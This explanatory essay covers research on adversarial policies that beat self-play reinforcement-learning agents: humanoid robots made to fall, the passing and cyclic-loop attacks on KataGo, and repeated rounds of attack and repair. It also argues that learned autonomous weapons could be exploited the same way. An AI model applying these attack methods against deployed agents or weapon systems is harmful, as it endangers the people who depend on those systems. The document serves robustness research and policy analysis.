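# Adversarial policies against superhuman game-playing AI and what they imply for autonomous weapons

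## What is an adversarial policy, and what is the military warning?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that beats one particular AI agent by provoking mistakes, but does badly against almost any other opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the idea with simulated robots that wrestled and took penalty kicks. Later attackers used the same approach to beat Go programs that play far above human level, and human players found related weaknesses in video-game agents built by OpenAI and DeepMind. These results matter to armed forces because researchers are now using methods from the same field to teach drones and combat aircraft to fight, and an enemy has good reason to look for moves that make these machines blunder.

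In this literature, an agent is a program that observes a situation and acts on it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The policy for a very simple game could be a short table, but for the agents discussed here it is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns what the agent observes into a move. Developers set those numbers by reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a reward when it does well and the training algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the successful actions more likely.

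An agent learning to compete needs an opponent to practise against. In self-play, the agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve at the same pace as it does. The method needs no human examples. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned entirely through self-play.

### Measuring a weakness

Most of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard small example, a win can be scored as 1 point, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Against a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, averaging 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.25. Any mixture of the three earns a weighted average of those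 scores, so nothing does better than always playing paper. That makes it the best response, the policy that scores highest against one given opponent.

A player who chooses each option with probability one third has no such weakness, because every opponent averages zero against that policy. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing policy alone. Game theorists call a set of policies with this property a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent, however clever or well informed, can push an equilibrium policy's average score below what it would get if both sides played perfectly.

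Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. It is the amount by which a best response earns more against the policy than it could earn against perfect play. If *u*(*q*, *p*) is the average score of policy *q* against policy *p*, and *v* is the score that *q*'s side gets when both sides play perfectly, then

exploitability of *p* = (the highest *u*(*q*, *p*) that any *q* can reach) − *v*.

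In rock-paper-scissors *v* is zero, so the rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 0.25. Over a thousand games, that adds up to a loss of about 250 points.

Always playing paper collects those points, but it is a terrible policy in general. Always playing scissors takes a full point from it every game, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the rock-heavy player. An adversarial policy likewise succeeds because it fits the one agent it was built to beat. The rock-heavy player's bias shows only against an opponent who leans towards paper. Against a perfect player, who uses the equilibrium mixture, it averages zero, as every player does.

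Rock-paper-scissors is also non-transitive, meaning its results run in a circle: paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beat paper. A non-transitive game has no ranking that predicts who will win, so a player can't become safe simply by moving up one, as they could if results were transitive.

### Why self-play ought to work, and why it may not

Self-play can fail to remove these weaknesses when an agent trains only against its latest copy. There is a reasonable argument that self-play should remove them unaided, because a copy that can exploit a fault in the agent will learn to do so, the agent will start losing, and training will correct the fault. But in rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts from the rock-heavy policy learns to play paper, the next version learns scissors, the one after that learns rock, and the cycle repeats forever, with each version beating its predecessor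 but being no harder to exploit.

Training against the whole record of past play solves this problem. In rock-paper-scissors, if the record contains too much rock, the agent plays more paper, which then makes scissors the better response, and in the long run the record approaches a third of each. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites work going back to 1951 for the general result that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium. An agent that reached this equilibrium would have no weakness for an attacker to exploit.

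The proofs describe a process that runs without limit, but real training is finite. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that self-play cannot guarantee an equilibrium within a finite amount of training, and that policies short of equilibrium are exploitable. It adds that in contests among many agents, finding even an approximate equilibrium belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Go also has roughly 10^172 possible states, and any training run visits only a tiny fraction of them. The agent practises only in the situations that it and its copies create, so a line of play that none of them tries goes untested.

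Training can also leave an agent easy to beat, because learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps. An agent and its copies may settle where no small change helps either side, even though a very different policy would win easily. Gleave and colleagues call this a local equilibrium, and distinguish it from a global one, where no change of policy helps, however large. They expected their attack to work on agents stuck in a local equilibrium because the attacker starts with random behaviour, which is probably very different from anything the victim has faced.

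These problems can remain even when agents become very strong. Wang and colleagues showed this in Go, where a policy that loses to amateurs beat a program that beats professionals. Their result is a counterexample to the 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real-world games become more transitive as skill rises, which would mean that only a stronger agent could beat a very strong one.

Researchers can calculate an agent's exploitability only in small games. In larger games, an attacker can train an opponent against the agent and see how well it scores. A successful attack proves that the agent is at least that exploitable, but a failed one proves little, since a more skilful attacker might have succeeded.

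### The first adversarial policies

The victims in Gleave and colleagues' experiments were policies that a group at OpenAI had trained by self-play and released to the public. They played two-player games in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and the one left standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies. Each victim had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent.

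The attackers could play unlimited practice matches and watch what the victim did, but they could not look inside its network. They also kept the victim's policy fixed. The researchers argued that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further learning cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the policy also makes the attack far easier. If the victim's rule for choosing actions never changes, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, like gravity or friction. The two-player game then becomes a single-player problem that standard reinforcement learning can handle. The adversary received a positive reward for winning a match and a negative one for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor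 cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its matches, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It dropped to the floor and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the two ever touching. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In Sumo Humans, a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of matches against the other two, less than ordinary opponents did.

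The adversarial policy did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim becomes more vulnerable as it observes more about its opponent, and it takes 24 numbers to describe the position of a humanoid's joints but only 15 for an ant's. This is plausible, but a comparison of two body types is weak evidence, because a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

The adversary won by finding particular positions that upset its victim, out of a great many that did not. The researchers checked whether any unfamiliar behavior would have worked as well by testing one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp on the floor. Both won less than 1% of matches in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo contests, so strangeness alone explains almost none of the adversary's success there. In Kick and Defend they won as many as 30% to 50%, so strangeness explains a fair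 part of the effect in that game.

In the most telling test, the researchers hid the adversary from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of its opponent's position at the starting position. They changed nothing else. The table shows the share of You Shall Not Pass matches that the runner lost, and the result of a repair the researchers tried afterwards.

| Runner | Lost to the ordinary blocker | Lost to the adversary |
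|---|---|---|
| As released | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see its opponent | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both opponents | 57% | about 10% |

Blinding the runner made it much worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the runner saw, not through physical interference. Activity inside the victims' networks fits this explanation, since it differed from activity in a normal match slightly more when the opponent was the adversary than when the opponent moved randomly.

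The same figures show that neither runner is simply better than the other. The sighted runner does better against an ordinary blocker but much worse against the adversary. This was surprising because the sports these contests imitate are close to transitive, and professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares the pattern to rock-paper-scissors and suggests that self-play may leave agents vulnerable because it assumes transitivity.

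To repair the runner, the researchers trained it further, sometimes against the adversary and sometimes against an ordinary blocker. Its losses to the adversary fell to about 10%, but it lost somewhat more often to the ordinary blocker. (A runner retrained against the adversary alone could no longer deal with ordinary blockers.) The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runners and found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first, but did so instead by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues saw this as partial progress, since the retrained runner no longer fell over just from seeing its opponent.

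The robot victims were trained through self-play, a method meant to make them hard to beat, and the attacker needed only a small fraction of their training. Both facts count against the objection that any policy will beat an opponent if it trains against that opponent for long enough. I think a more serious reservation comes from Wang and colleagues, who describe the robot victims as below human level and note that in such simulations an adversary can often win by causing small changes in what the victim does. Small changes can be enough to make a humanoid with poor balance fall. The robot experiments show that self-play can leave large weaknesses, but they don't show whether a really strong agent would have them too.

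### The military warning

The victims in these experiments did well on average but very badly at worst, and Gleave remarks that their adversaries do not look like challenging opponents to a human. A rare, absurd defeat is only a curiosity in a board game, but a weapon's enemy will be trying to cause one. When Wang and colleagues presented the Go attack at a machine-learning conference in 2023, they listed autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and automated traders among the uses in which being superhuman most of the time does not help if the system can still fail catastrophically. In *AI’s Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) expects the speed, precision and coordination of game agents to be valuable in war, but warns that their brittleness could be fatal in combat, where no rules limit what the enemy may try.

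The United States has described lethal autonomous weapons to the United Nations as systems that can pick out and attack targets without further action by an operator. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports the complaint that this wording could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The warning here covers only weapons whose manoeuvres or attacks follow a learned policy. The paper also lists brittleness as one risk among several. For example, a system tested only in temperate Europe may perform poorly in the tropics. The warning here is about a different risk, because an enemy can deliberately search for a weapon's errors, while terrain and weather do not adapt to them.

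The argument from games to war has five premises. If all of them hold, a force that relies on autonomous weapons could keep losing to an opponent that is weaker by every ordinary measure. If one fails, the conclusion is more limited. For example, a vulnerability does no harm in battle if no enemy can find it.

1. Strong agents trained through self-play can stay exploitable. The premise does not require every such agent to have a serious weakness. It requires only that skill against ordinary opponents, even superhuman skill, is no proof that the weakness is absent.

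2. Developers train combat agents in similar ways. There is already enough reinforcement learning in air combat for Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, to review it as a field, and Hansen, Louette and colleagues, at the University of Liège, report benefits from self-play in simulated drone combat. Real aircraft have followed: Sandia Lab News' *Teaching drones to play tag* (2026) describes drones, taught by reinforcement learning, that win by making their pursuers crash into each other. The similarity has to extend to whatever causes the weakness in game agents, and a shared family of algorithms may not be enough.

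3. An enemy can find the weakness. The attackers in the robot experiments had unlimited practice matches. Those in Go had gray-box access, which means that they could run the victim on any input and see its output, though not its internal weights. An enemy without a copy of the weapon would have to practise on a substitute and count on transfer, the success of an attack developed against one agent when it is used on another. Ma and colleagues relaxed a different requirement. Their attack worked in simulated team contests although the attacker saw only part of what was going on, but it still needed matches against the victim itself.

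4. The enemy can use the weakness repeatedly before anyone repairs it. Manufacturers of drones and robots have good reason to freeze a policy before delivery, since a machine that experiments in the field may crash. Ma and colleagues note that the interval between updates might last months or even years, and that an attack on one manufacturer's system threatens everyone who uses it. Against this, Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, observes that attackers can probe a computer network over and over, while encounters between autonomous weapons may be episodic.

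5. Speed does not make up for the weakness. The attraction of autonomy in combat is largely that machines react faster than people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also produces a podcast, Scharre asked how a country should respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster, and described the pressure to speed up in return. A defender might hope that quick reactions would let an agent recover from a blunder, or win before the enemy's trick took effect. The fifth premise denies this. An agent whose policy selects the wrong action in some situation will still select it when it decides in a millisecond, and a human supervisor will have less time to step in.

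## How did a weak player beat superhuman Go programs?

The simulated robots were clumsy, so their defeats did not show whether a strong agent would have weaknesses as large. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Professionals and enthusiasts had been practising with KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

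### How a capture works

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board that usually has 19 lines each way. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and a group of two has six. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty, then removes all its stones from the board.

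A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group is dead if it can't enclose two such points, join a safe group or capture the stones around it. Experienced players leave dead stones on the board, since the opponent can't save them and capturing them takes extra moves.

Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Each side counts its remaining stones and the empty points it has surrounded, and White gets a bonus, here 6.5 points, for moving second. KataGo scores automatically, under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go that removes a stone only if it could not survive even if its owner made any number of moves in a row. Every other stone counts as alive, and an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to neither player.

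### Training an opponent for KataGo

For any position, KataGo's neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program can play straight from the move probabilities, without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is about as good as a weak professional when it plays this way, and stronger than any human when it searches with more than 128 visits a move.

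The attackers had gray-box access to this network. As in the robot experiments, they kept the victim fixed and had the adversary play against it repeatedly. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's search also had to change. Before each move, a program of this kind builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. In self-play it can assume that the opponent chooses moves as it would itself, because the opponent is a copy. That assumption fails against KataGo. So whenever the tree reached one of the victim's turns, the adversary's search ran the victim's network and drew a reply from the probabilities it gave. At the adversary's own turns, the search explored the move *c* with the highest value of

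*V*(*c*) + *α* × *P*(*c*) × √(*S* − 1) / (1 + *S*(*c*)).

Here *V*(*c*) is the average estimated result of the positions already examined after *c*, and *P*(*c*) is the probability that the adversary's network gives to *c*. *S*(*c*) is the number of positions examined after *c*, and *S* is the number examined from the current position. Both counts leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to play. *V*(*c*) steers the search towards moves that have worked so far, while the rest of the formula steers it towards moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. The constant *α* sets the balance between these two parts.

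This method predicts the victim perfectly only when the victim plays without search. Simulating the victim's search as well would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits the victim makes, so the researchers mostly left it out.

The adversary's network started with random settings. The attackers had no access to KataGo's weights, and a random start made training more likely to find odd weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might just have become a better Go player. But a random player loses almost every game to KataGo, so it gets little useful feedback. To address this, the attackers trained the network to predict other things too, such as who would end up owning each point, which it could learn even from a lost game. They also used a curriculum in which the adversary first faced an early version of KataGo, saved during that program's own training, and moved on to a stronger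 one each time its win rate passed a set threshold.

The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, and evaluating a position took about a fiftieth of the computation.

### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It took territory in one corner and left stones scattered in the area that KataGo controlled. A human would call those stones dead and award the game to KataGo. But KataGo passed without capturing them, then the adversary passed, which ended the game. Under the computer rules, the scattered stones kept that area from counting as KataGo's territory, so the adversary won with its one corner.

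Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its lead at about 134 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Go players soon objected that the attack only exploited a scoring technicality. In an online discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, one of them argued that KataGo was built to play against people and would have won these games under any rules people use. One of the researchers replied that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as input, and that KataGo would not have won under any rule set of this type that it supports. Wang and colleagues add that the rules in their tests were at least as common in KataGo's training as any others, and that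 they had switched off the optional settings that make it pass more readily against people.

This answers the charge that the researchers tested KataGo under foreign rules. Another participant made a better objection, that positions like these may have been so rare in training that the network had little chance to learn about them, and that a little search corrects the mistake anyway. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early workshop version of the research, reported winning over 80% of games against KataGo with nearly superhuman amounts of search. The researchers later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, and the attack failed once KataGo had 32 visits a move, which they estimated to be well short of superhuman strength. The passing attack therefore exposed a fault in the network but did not show that it could beat a superhuman player.

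The researchers fixed the fault by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely secure territory. The adversary then lost every game. The repaired program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits.

The repair created a new weakness. In some positions, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever side plays there first loses its stones. The right choice is to pass, which the repaired program could not do. In a separate training run, an adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the repaired program but lost to the original.

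### The cyclic attack

The researchers repaired KataGo so that training would not get stuck on the passing trick and the adversary would have to look for another attack, as they explain on their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. They then started again with a new adversary and a curriculum of 28 stages. In the first eleven, it played successively stronger versions of the repaired KataGo without search. In the rest, it played the strongest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

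The new adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the repaired program when that program played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. It won 97.3% against the unrepaired program at the same setting, so the repair had not caused the weakness. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

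Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary opened poorly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it. KataGo's surrounding stones later joined into a closed loop around it.

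From move 74 onwards, the adversary built a second wall around the outside of the loop. This took more than a hundred moves, and at any point KataGo could easily have saved its stones, but it played elsewhere. The researchers' Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. At move 189 the adversary trapped the stones in the loop. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had lost too much to recover.

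In the sample of games on *Adversarial policies in Go* against KataGo with 4,096 visits, seven of the adversary's eight wins are by more than 100 points, and its two losses are by even more. The attack gives up most of the board to build the loop, so the result depends on the capture. In each of ten defeats that the expert studied, the adversary had built a loop or was one stone short of one. KataGo broke through the outer wall in six of them. In the other four, the adversary missed a chance to make the capture, sometimes because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend.

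The adversary learned this strategy gradually. Early in training, it won through scattered captures in which the expert could see no consistent plan. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties, but only some of these groups were loops. It came to rely mainly on loops at around 270 million steps. It did not learn to set the trap early enough to beat a KataGo that searched well until near 500 million steps.

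Strange play alone would not have been enough. The researchers tried four simple strategies, including playing at random, playing around the edge of the board, and mirroring KataGo's moves. Playing around the edge won 45% of games as White against the original program without search, usually because of White's bonus points. None of the four had much success against the repaired program, even when it played without search.

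Training either adversary took much less computation than training KataGo, which took at least 15,881 GPU-days. A GPU-day is one day of computation on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. The passing adversary needed 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's total, and the cyclic adversary needed 2,223, or 14%. Most of the cyclic adversary's computation went into the last stages of training, where KataGo's deep search made every game take more computation. The cyclic adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo, and a version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation already won 94% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

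### Beginners who beat the adversary

A program that beats KataGo after 14% as much training could simply be a better Go player that learned more efficiently. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call such a program an attack. They were looking for a non-transitive result, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary.

Tony Wang, a member of the research team and a novice at Go, beat both adversaries. According to *Human games*, a page of the project website, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

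The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it played people. The researchers doubt that correct predictions would have helped much, because their adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo. For example, an adversary trained against the newest version did worse against an older, weaker one.

### Beating other programs

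The researchers then tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. At the settings used in these tests, both programs usually beat KataGo with 128 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also tried the attack after studying the adversary's games, playing without computer help.

| Attacker | Opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|
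| Cyclic adversary | KataGo, 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Cyclic adversary | Leela Zero, up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 (6.1%) |
| Cyclic adversary | ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | 6 of 9 |
| Pelrine | A KataGo bot on KGS | 14 of 15 |

Even the adversary's low win rates against the other two programs are surprising, because a novice should never beat programs this strong. In the discussion that follows the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers points out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would rank among the best 250 or so. The adversary won these games with the same trick, even though its search predicted the moves of a different program from the one it was playing.

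Pelrine did far better than the adversary against Leela Zero, because Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it to a different opponent, while the adversary had learned to exploit KataGo's particular replies. The method is to build a small group inside the program's territory, let the program surround it, loosely surround the program's stones in turn, and then fill their liberties while the program plays elsewhere. Pelrine also won one game each against KataGo and Leela Zero when they were set to 100,000 visits a move. The bot on KGS, then the strongest available there, lost to Pelrine even with a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

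Pelrine had neither access to the KGS bot's inner workings nor a large collection of its games. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an attack on a public program and then use it on a private one. Their results support this when the two programs are built in much the same way, as all of these were.

### Was KataGo ever superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that it may be wrong to call KataGo superhuman if a strong amateur can beat it in nearly every game. A reader objected that finding the winning strategy took a large training run, so a computer deserved part of the credit. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that a player who wins with a prepared line has still won.

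The reply is fair, but the disagreement is mostly about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is superhuman in the ordinary sense, since even the best players would lose almost every game to it if they played good Go in the usual way. Humans can still beat it, so it doesn't meet a stricter definition that requires it to be unbeatable by any human. The first premise of the argument about autonomous weapons requires only the ordinary sense.

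The evidence that KataGo is superhuman even in the ordinary sense is indirect. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and Wang and colleagues used a chain of matches between programs to estimate KataGo's strength from that result. They estimated that KataGo with 512 visits has an Elo rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often each player will win, and at this gap the human would be expected to win about one game in 44. The calculation assumes that results are transitive, which the adversary disproved. But the adversary had trained against this one victim, so its wins give little reason to doubt the estimate for a professional who had never heard of the attack.

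### What goes wrong inside the network

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning show how badly it misjudges the loop. They stay above 99% for most of a typical game, then collapse, often only one move before the capture and long after the stones could have been saved. The adversary's estimates for the same games change much more gradually.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the loop but didn't change which groups were alive or dead, how many liberties they had, or what the best next moves were. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically. The network has about forty layers, and its activity for the two positions was similar until layer 26, where two or three of the layer's 256 channels differed across the whole board. The researchers caution that the fault may begin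 earlier and only become most visible there.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested how the fault might arise. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, and information from one side of the board must pass through many layers to reach the other. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu describes a simple way such a network could count a group's liberties, by passing running totals along the connected stones. If a stone receives a total of three from the east and has one free point of its own, the network passes a total of four to the west.

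This works for a group that branches like a tree, because the count never reaches the same stone twice. In a loop it does, so the network counts the same liberties again. A loop with eight liberties might then look as if it had sixteen or more, and a group with that many seems to need no defence. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already included. Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so learning the harder method would have done very little to improve the network's results in training.

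Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea. The essay's author doubted that it explained everything, because KataGo handles other problems in which one group surrounds another well. Wu replied that this supports the theory. When he edited a position so that the surrounding stones no longer joined up in a loop but the group inside was still trapped, KataGo judged it correctly. This is good evidence that the loop matters, but weaker evidence for double counting in particular, since nobody had traced that calculation through the network.

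It is also unclear how much of the weakness comes from convolution and how much from self-play. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudge loops, but all of them use convolutional networks and learned in the same general way as AlphaZero, so comparing them can't separate the two causes. The causes may also work together, with convolution making the wrong method easy to learn and self-play seldom correcting it because neither copy has learned to build the trap. KataGo's developers have since added loops to its training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues found new versions of the cyclic attack that beat the retrained program (*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, 2024).

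### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

At least one other strong Go program besides KataGo has lost to an opponent trained against it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, a 2020 DeepMind paper, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues set out to estimate exploitability in large games. They too froze the victim and trained an opponent whose search consulted the victim's policy. They first tried the method on Liar's Dice and a cut-down form of poker, games small enough that they could also calculate exploitability exactly. With neural networks, the method found between 86% and 97% of the victims' true exploitability. They then used it against a copy of AlphaZero they had trained themselves.

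Wang and colleagues report the Go results from a later version of that paper. The trained opponent won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search, and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits a move. Nobody had tested this copy of AlphaZero against people, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with other programs. Their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human, depending on the comparison. The attack on KataGo is therefore much clearer evidence about superhuman play. Outsiders can also check it, because KataGo is public and DeepMind's program is not. The AlphaZero result is valuable because a different team found a serious weakness in a different program.

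Timbers and colleagues also note that exploitability is a limited measure. A strong chess program that always loses to one brilliant line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the weakness. By that standard KataGo's two faults are very different, since the cyclic attack took about 110 times as much computing power as the passing attack. But this measures only the training needed to discover a weakness. Pelrine was able to use the cyclic attack without a training run, because he had the records of the adversary's games.

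## Can the weakness be trained away?

Large loops in danger were rare in KataGo's training, so the obvious repair is to add more of them. Go is a favourable place to try this. An attacker can only make legal moves, KataGo already plays far better than any human, and a player who knows the cyclic attack can easily teach a novice to stop it. (The novice captures the small group inside the loop before the adversary can finish surrounding the loop itself.)

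In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had already made one by starting some training games from hand-written positions that contained loops. The researchers made the other two, putting one program through nine rounds of attack and defence and building another with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. With enough search, all three programs could beat the original cyclic adversary in nearly every game, but they lost to new adversaries trained against them.

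The amount of computation used to train each adversary matters, because a second KataGo trained with as much computation as the first would win half the games without exploiting any weakness. The figures in the last column of the table include all the earlier training that each adversary built on.

| Repaired program | What the new adversary does | Victim's visits a move | Games the adversary won | Adversary's computation as a share of the victim's |
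|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Captures a loop | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Accepts a "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Captures a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | Captures a loop with a small centre | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Captures a loop on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Hand-written positions

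In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack as starting points for 0.08% of its self-play games. KataGo played both sides, so it practised both the attack and the defence. Online players then found other arrangements of loops, and as the developers added these, the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary eventually stopped winning altogether.

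Wang and colleagues responded by training their adversary further, this time against the repaired program. It won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits a move. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against the strongest network of December 2023, which had been trained with the repair for a full year, and it won 65% of games.

This adversary still captured loops, but it built almost the same shape inside them every time, whereas the original adversary had varied its shapes. The researchers suspect the repair stopped many of the loops from working, so the adversary specialised in one that still worked. If they are right, the repair reduced the weakness without removing it.

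In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks to its training. By May, the adversary that had won 65% of its games was winning 3%. The researchers then fine-tuned another adversary, which learned to build bigger, oblong loops and won 75% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo by then, but it started from an adversary that had already taken 3,378 GPU-days to train. The new adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

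People could copy these attacks too, but the repair had made some loops much harder for a human to exploit than others. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the specialised loop, at 512 visits, but beat it on the third attempt with the bigger loop, at 4,096 visits.

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but Tseng and colleagues would have had to adapt their software to run them. Their results therefore do not show whether a larger network would resist the attacks.

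### An attack without a loop

To find a wider variety of attacks, the researchers started training the "gift" adversary from an early version of the cyclic adversary, saved before it had learned to rely on loops.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Most versions of Go have such a rule, because otherwise a game could repeat forever. KataGo places a stone next to one of its own, where the adversary can capture both with a single move. Normally KataGo could then capture the stone that made the capture. But that would return the board to its position before KataGo added its stone, so the rule forbids it. The adversary gains a free move and uses it to save a group that should have been dead.

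*Positional adversarial training*, a page of the project website, describes one such game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when losing them would have done no harm, and repeated the offer several times. Meanwhile, the adversary made one of the two enclosed points that its dead group at the top of the board needed to live. When KataGo offered two stones there at move 344, the adversary captured them and secured the second point. KataGo was still ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

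The mistake is hard to explain. KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. Giving away the stones would gain nothing even without superko. The loop repair doesn't seem to be the cause either, because Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions.

This attack is more fragile than the cyclic one. It works much less well when KataGo searches more deeply, and Pelrine could copy it only when KataGo was limited to one visit per move. KataGo's developers also stopped this adversary quickly, since it won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. But making KataGo completely safe against loops would still have left it open to this attack.

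### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers cared mainly about ordinary playing strength, so they kept attack positions to a tiny share of its training. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for safety. They took a KataGo network from 2022, before any repair, and had it play 18% of its training games against the cyclic adversary and the rest against itself. When its results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version. They completed nine rounds of these two steps.

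With 256 visits a move, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained against, and it also beat all the earlier adversaries. Yet the defenders rarely won every game, which is strange because the adversaries play so badly in other ways. The final defender lost about two-thirds of its games to the KataGo network it had started from, but it was still clearly superhuman.

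The adversary from the ninth round, which no defender had practised against, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits. It also won 36% against KataGo's December 2023 network at the same setting, although it had never trained against that program.

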